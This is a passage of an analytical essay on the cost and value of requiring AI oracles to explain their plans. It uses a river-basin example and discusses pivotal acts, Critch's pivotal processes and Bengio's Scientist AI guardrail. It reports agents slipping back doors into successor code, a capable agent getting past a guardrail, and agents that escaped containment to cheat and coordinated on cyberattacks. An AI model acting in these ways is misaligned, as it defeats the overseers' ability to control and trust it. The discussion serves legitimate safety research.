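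The model so far assumes that good plans are as easy to explain as bad ones. Yudkowsky would expect the best plans to be the hardest to explain, because they rely on knowledge people lack. Suppose people can follow the easiest 1% of plans, and the correlation between a plan's value and how easy it is to explain is −0.5. The best plan they can follow is only about 2.1 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of −0.8, it is about 0.3, hardly better than a plan picked at random. But if good plans tend to be easier to explain, with a correlation of +0.5, the figure is 4.7, so requiring an explanation reduces the plan's value very little.

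The evidence is mixed on whether this correlation is positive or negative. AlphaZero's retreating queen and the legibility tax that Kirchner and colleagues measured suggest that strength and clarity conflict to some extent. But a plan with few steps has fewer ways to fail, and one with backup measures is both more robust and easier to defend in a debate. The correlation may well be positive for a water plan and strongly negative for a plan that depends on new physics.

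An oracle can also make up for the loss by searching more plans. If 1% of plans are explainable regardless of their value, searching 100 million plans restores the original 4.9 but takes 100 times as much computation. With a correlation of −0.5, the oracle would have to search tens of trillions of plans. A longer search also turns up more plans with persuasive but wrong explanations, so a loss of safety could offset the authority's gain in power.

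The model understates the value of explanations by assuming that the oracle's scores are perfect. Suppose instead that the errors in the scores vary as much as the plans' true values do. The plan with the highest score out of a million will then have a true value of only about 3.4 on average, because of the optimiser's curse. If explanations revealed the true value of each of the 10,000 explainable plans, the best of those would be worth 3.9. The authority would then do better by insisting on explanations, even though it would consider only a hundredth as many plans. Real explanations reveal much less, but even imperfect ones can recover some of the power lost by considering fewer plans.

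### Recovering power by taking more time

Waiting can often increase the share of plans that people can explain. One way is for the authority to ask for the explanation in stages. If it approves only the next year's measures, the oracle has to explain what to do in a wet, a normal and a dry year. Over ten years that makes 30 cases, instead of 59,049 possible sequences of years, and the later explanations can use what happened in the earlier years. Christiano expects early AI systems to carry out ambitious projects in a similar way, by combining skills they learned on smaller tasks that gave quick feedback, in large collaborations that at first involve many people.

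Staging takes time, and it restricts which plans the authority can use. If each annual review takes two months, the ten-year plan will include 20 months of reviews, though work can continue during some of them. A plan that needs a large, irreversible step in the first year, such as a new dam, gains little from being explained in stages. People can also approve every part of a plan separately and still end up with a whole that fails, as in Wentworth's example of the 100 workers.

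A trial can replace an explanation that nobody can give, as it did for the proteins. Laboratory tests are quick, but a trial of water prices takes at least two dry seasons. Running three such trials one after another would take six of the authority's ten years. The authority could run them at the same time in different districts, but it would then learn less about how the measures affect each other. A two-year trial also can't show what happens in year six.

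Better tools can shorten the checking. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike considers a language model that writes a whole program. People would struggle to find all the subtle bugs in it, but they can judge possible bugs much more easily if a second model points them out. Suppose the basin's control software has 100,000 lines and an engineer can read 200 lines an hour. Reading all of it would take 500 hours, whereas checking 50 suspicious places for half an hour each would take 25. The saving depends on the second model pointing to the right places, since nobody has read the rest.

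People can also study for longer. Mathematicians will presumably understand more of the AI proofs in a few years than they do now, and the grandmasters might have matched more of AlphaZero's moves after months of training. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on the harm it might prevent. If the shortages cost the basin 50 million dollars a year, and another year of study lowers the chance of a billion-dollar mistake by ten percentage points, the study saves 100 million dollars on average and costs 50 million. If it lowers the chance by only two points, it saves 20 million on average, and the authority should stop studying and decide. The calculation is much harder when somebody else may act on an unexplained plan in the meantime.

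## Whether explainable plans could stop others from building dangerous AI

Suppose a neighbouring authority upstream has its own oracle and never asks it for reasons. While the first authority spends two dry seasons testing water prices, its neighbour could start filling a new reservoir, leaving too little water for the first authority's plan to work. That damage would stay within the river basin. Yudkowsky thinks that a powerful enough AI would kill everyone, including people who had handled their own AI carefully, if its makers had not solved alignment, the problem of getting an AI to do what they intend. On this view, a developer with a safe oracle also has to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI, so it needs plans that are powerful enough to do that as well as safe.

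### The task that critics set

In his June 2022 list, Yudkowsky argues that a safe but weak system would not help. The chips that train AI are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. A sponge does nothing dangerous either, he writes, but it does not stop a rival from destroying the world six months later. He concludes that somebody has to carry out a pivotal act while only a few developers have systems powerful enough to destroy the world.

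His usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that most AI runs on. He uses it only to indicate how powerful the act would have to be, not as a proposal. He also argues that no weak act would be enough. If people could stop every dangerous project without AI, they could do it now, but their opponents are about as capable as they are. They would need an AI that can work out things they can't, and he thinks such an AI would be too powerful for its limits alone to make it safe.

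In the 2021 conversations between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky estimated that the leaders would have, at best, between three months and two years before too many others caught up. Ngo suggested using the AI to make faster progress on alignment than people can. Yudkowsky thought this was more dangerous than having it design nanomachines, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail.

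The need for a pivotal act depends heavily on how dangerous each developer is. Suppose that five developers each have an independent 10% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in three years is 1 − 0.9^15, or 79%. If better methods cut each developer's risk to 1% a year, the three-year chance falls to 14% without a pivotal act. But if each developer's risk is 90% a year and better methods only cut it to 50%, a catastrophe within three years remains almost certain. Yudkowsky's view is closer to the second case, while people who hope to make every developer somewhat safer assume something closer to the first.

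### Four answers an oracle could give

A long comment below *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, evidently by Soares, argues that asking an oracle for a pivotal act would not avoid the danger. The world is too large and chaotic for anyone to write the whole plan in advance. Even if a plan for biology experiments could list every possible result, a surprising one might call for new concepts as well as a different next step. The planner would have to think through discoveries that never happen, while a reasoner, which observes and decides as it goes, only has to make sense of the results that occur.

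Planning researchers faced a version of this problem long before language models. Some had suggested analysing every possible situation beforehand and storing what to do in each, so that a system could look up the right action. Ginsberg argued in *Universal Planning* that this was almost always a bad idea, even ignoring the effort of the analysis. If 30 gauges in the river basin can each read high or low, the lookup table needs about a billion entries.

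Soares concludes that the oracle can give only four kinds of answer. It can report that it found no plan, or that it ran out of time or memory, and neither answer is useful. It can recommend running a reasoner in real time, and then people have to align the reasoner. Or it can ask for fresh observations and return one action at a time, usually without anyone being able to tell what the action is for. In that case people have to align the oracle itself, and calling it an oracle only makes them feel safer. Soares allows that an enormous amount of fast trial and error might cure cancer without a reasoner, but he knows of no pivotal act that looks so easy.

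A demand for explanations makes the answer "no plan found" more informative, because the river authority could ask what ruled out the best candidates. If the oracle has 300 workable plans that nobody can understand, the authority can spend more time studying them. If every plan fails after three dry years in a row, the authority can build more storage. But the demand also makes "no plan found" a more common answer, because the oracle must discard plans that people can't understand. When the oracle runs out of time, an explanation of its unfinished work lets people continue it if they still have time themselves.

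Explanations make a bigger difference when the oracle gives a plan one step at a time. Bengio's 2025 paper describes scientific research in this form. The system holds several theories and proposes an experiment that should help tell them apart, and people carry it out. The results go into the data, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the authority thinks it equally likely that farmers will respond to higher prices by switching crops or by pumping groundwater. The oracle proposes measuring the wells in one district, and assigns a probability of 0.9 to the water table staying level if farmers switch and 0.2 if they pump. Settling the question completely would provide one bit of information, and this test would provide about 0.4 bits on average. People can therefore see the reason for the measurement before anyone takes it, and can check whether the two theories really imply different results.

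This answers Soares well when each step is meant to learn something. It is less convincing when each step is a move against an opponent, because the purpose of a move may depend on replies that have not happened yet. Also, if people need a day to check each step, a plan with 1,000 steps takes about 2.7 years, which is longer than Yudkowsky's window.

None of the four answers would apply to a formal proof, because it is complete when the oracle delivers it and nobody has to decide anything afterwards. Yudkowsky told Ngo that if an AI could save the world just by proving theorems, without having to explain them to people, this would immediately become "the obvious line of research to pursue". An AI that explains things well has to understand how people think, which he considers one of the dangerous abilities, but a program can check a proof without the AI knowing anything about its readers.

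This is a disadvantage of demanding explanations in ordinary language, but nobody has found a theorem whose proof would stop other people from building AI. The proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 settled famous problems but didn't stop any rival developer from continuing. Proofs could still help with part of the task, for example by showing that a program for monitoring chips cannot hide what it records.

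### Explaining a handover

One of the basin plan's 40 steps puts a control program in charge of the dams, which is a small example of the answer that recommends a reasoner. The oracle might justify this step with flood records showing that human operators usually opened the gates several hours too late, and with a simulation in which the program prevents nine of the last eleven overflows. The authority's engineers can check both the records and the simulation.

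If the program sets the gates once an hour, it will make about 87,600 decisions in ten years, all after the oracle wrote its explanation. In year six, the program might flood a village's fields to protect a town. The flood records that justified installing the program do not show whether it was right to flood those fields.

If a dam's control program only opens the gates when the reservoir is 90% full, an explanation of that rule covers every later decision. A formal proof can set limits on a more complicated program, such as a maximum water level. But if the program learns from every season, the rules it will follow years later don't yet exist when officials approve it. A program that has to stop others from building dangerous AI would need to learn in this way, because developers would change their methods as soon as they saw what it was doing.

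Soares also asks where the reasoner would come from. The oracle might design one with a clear structure and readable goals, but he thinks such minds are harder to build than messy ones, since otherwise people would already be building them. He expects the first capable reasoner to emerge from long training in many environments, with goals that nobody can easily identify or separate from the rest of its mind. An oracle could then give excellent reasons to believe the reasoner will succeed without anyone knowing what else the reasoner might do.

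The authority could also require the control program to explain each important decision, but it would have to choose which decisions count as important, and there may not be time to read the explanations during a flood. An automatic guardrail could check all 87,600 decisions, but the authority would then be relying on the guardrail's judgement.

Soares's list leaves out the possibility that people themselves act as the reasoner. Commenters on the same post argued about whether an oracle could write a book that makes a beginner much better at chess. One thought the book might teach a hundred new concepts as useful as the ones players already have. Another pointed out that an oracle able to do this might also write a book that makes AI safety researchers much better at their work.

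In the river basin, the oracle could write a training course for the dam operators instead of a program to replace them. Its main output would then be an explanation, and the operators could give reasons for their later decisions. This would preserve some of the oracle's advantage, though perhaps not much, since even grandmasters learned only part of what AlphaZero's moves could teach them. Operators would also act more slowly than a program, and so would people trying to stop a fast-moving AI.

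### Many legitimate steps instead of one act

A plan to disable other people's chips works only if the owners do not read the explanation first. The developer could show the explanation to a few trusted checkers, but not to the governments and companies the plan would affect. Explanations are more useful for plans that many parties carry out openly.

Andrew Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, argues for plans of this kind. He agrees with Yudkowsky that an act powerful enough to protect the world could not rely on weakness to be safe, and concludes that no single institution should attempt one. A laboratory that intends to destroy everyone's chips frightens its rivals, who then race to carry out their own pivotal acts first. It also has to employ people willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders, and its managers might reasonably worry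 about what else those people would do.

Critch still wants a world in which nobody can easily run a dangerous AI, but he wants many institutions to bring it about. His example is an "AI immune system", with a much more secure internet and a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if states and companies each designed, approved and installed parts of it. Critch thinks attempting the process is safer and more practical than a pivotal act, because the world changes piece by piece and fewer people have reason to panic, but he does not predict that it will succeed.

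In the comments, Yudkowsky asked who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He wrote that he had chosen the example of burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such measures are, and that Critch's proposal seemed less frightening because it was vague. Other commenters asked what would happen if the system raised a false alarm, or suspected a computer in Russia or China. One argued that a system complex enough to recognise rogue AI would probably be hackable.

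These are strong objections to the immune system, but they do not refute Critch's argument about how fear affects rivals. They also show why a pivotal process needs explanations. A government deciding whether to allow pulse devices on its territory would ask everything Yudkowsky asked, and could refuse until it had answers. But each government might check only its own part, leaving nobody to check the whole process.

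The Scientist AI's guardrail might also favour a shared process. Bengio and colleagues list several harms it could check for, including a concentration of economic, computing or political resources in a single actor. A plan for one laboratory to shut down all the others would probably cause this harm, so a guardrail that checked for it should block the plan. A plan that divides the work and the control among 20 countries would be more likely to pass.

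### What Bengio wants his system to do

Bengio's 2025 paper proposes using the Scientist AI to speed up scientific research, act as a guardrail on other AI systems, and help people find out whether anyone can build a reliably safe superintelligent agent. The last use resembles Ngo's suggestion of using AI for alignment research. The paper's main argument for it is that the Scientist AI would be easier to trust than an agent with its own aims, which could slip a back door into its successor's code that people might not be able to find.

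Bengio accepts part of Yudkowsky's argument. Hostile people could turn a system without goals into a dangerous agent, and regulations and treaties reduce this risk without removing it. A safe superintelligent agent may be necessary to defend everyone else, so Bengio does not expect an oracle that only answers questions to be enough forever.

In a spring 2026 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said the guardrail comes first because companies can add it to the agents they already have, and it might gain some time. The next step is an agent based on the same Predictor. It would choose actions by estimating how likely each one is to achieve the user's goal without breaking a safety goal.

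Bengio conceded that a very capable agent trained separately to get past a guardrail will succeed, because neural networks always make some mistakes. He therefore wants to use one network as both agent and guardrail, and train it so that the agent does not exploit questions on which the guardrail is unsure. This protects people only from agents whose developers choose to include the guardrail. Bengio pointed out that somebody could remove it on purpose or tell an AI to fend for itself.

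He relies on changing other developers' incentives. He thinks companies take excessive risks because a company that slows down alone drops out of the race, and governments hesitate to regulate because they fear giving other countries an advantage. A safe, competitive method would weaken both motives. Most companies would want to use it, and governments could require it without giving up the benefits of AI.

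The need for such a method has become more obvious. In September 2026, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* discussed recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and coordinated on goals nobody had given them, such as cyberattacks. Bengio hypothesises that this behaviour comes from training systems to imitate people and then rewarding them for results, and he believes that better governance and a different way of training could correct it.

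This strategy is more realistic than a pivotal act if developers have years to change course, but it does not meet Yudkowsky's challenge if they have only months. Bengio thought a small guardrail could be ready fairly quickly, but he expected the agent to take "more years than months". A demonstration would also have to persuade companies that he describes as too absorbed in competing to pay much attention to a different approach.

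### Reasons that rivals can check

Bengio hopes that a group of countries will agree to develop advanced AI safely, not to use it to dominate others, and to share the benefits. Explanations could help most with such an agreement. If one country's oracle recommends a limit on the size of training runs, other countries have no reason to trust the oracle or its owner. If the oracle's explanation can be checked, they do not need to, because each country can give the argument to its own scientists, test it with its own models and look for any hidden advantage to the country that proposed the limit.

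Suppose that the river in the basin plan flows into another country, and the upstream authority promises that its new program will leave enough water for the farms downstream. The downstream government will not accept this promise just because a foreign machine predicted it, but it might accept a water-balance program that its own engineers can run and border gauges that both sides can read. It would not sign an unexplained plan, even one that might manage the river better.

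Explaining a proposed treaty could make it much more likely to succeed. In a simple model, the treaty needs at least seven of ten governments to join, and each decides independently. If an unexplained proposal convinces each government with probability 0.5, the treaty succeeds 17% of the time. If good reasons raise the probability to 0.9, it succeeds about 99% of the time. A weaker plan can therefore achieve more than a stronger one if governments are more likely to adopt it.

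Real governments base their decisions partly on what they expect each other to do, and they may reject a proposal that they fully understand. A country may agree that the race is dangerous and keep racing because it expects the others to cheat. It then needs a way to verify that they comply. Bengio wants more research on changes to software and chips that would let the United States and China check each other's promises despite their distrust. An oracle could help by explaining which measurements would reveal a secret training run and how somebody might fake them, but the same explanation would also help a country that planned to cheat.

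Publishing reasons can also be dangerous because the most convincing evidence that a training method is dangerous may be a working example, which other developers could copy. Ten governments could also all accept a persuasive but wrong explanation if they share a blind spot. Rob Wiblin, the 80,000 Hours interviewer, raised another worry with Bengio: if only the coalition's members have powerful AI, they might use it against everyone else. Bengio replied that the coalition should begin with democracies committed to the public good and eventually include the whole world.

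### What it costs to wait for an explanation

Until such an agreement exists, developers who demand explanations bear a cost that their rivals avoid. Bengio expects training a Scientist AI to cost about as much as training an ordinary model of the same size. But a company that uses one to monitor an equally capable agent has to train both, which roughly doubles the computing cost. He thought a guardrail might need less computing, because it only has to predict harm. Building a full-scale Scientist AI from scratch would cost billions of dollars.

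Delay may be the bigger problem. Suppose a careful developer is nine months ahead of a careless one and spends two months checking each new generation of models before using it for further research. If the two otherwise advance at the same speed, the lead falls to one month after four generations and disappears during the fifth. The careless developer might also lose time by following a plan with a hidden flaw. With an ordinary product, that would partly make up for the time the careful developer spent checking, but a mistake with an AI that could kill everyone would harm the careful developer too.

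A developer can reduce the delay by continuing other research during the checks and by saving the slowest checks for irreversible steps. It might also win customers who need reliable systems. Wiblin suggested banks and the military, and Bengio agreed that early versions of the Scientist AI would probably be used in such fields. But these measures only slow the loss of the lead. A law requiring every developer to explain its plans would remove the disadvantage within one country, but removing it between countries would require a treaty. In the example, the careful developer can check four generations of models before it falls behind, so governments would have to agree on the treaty before the fifth generation.
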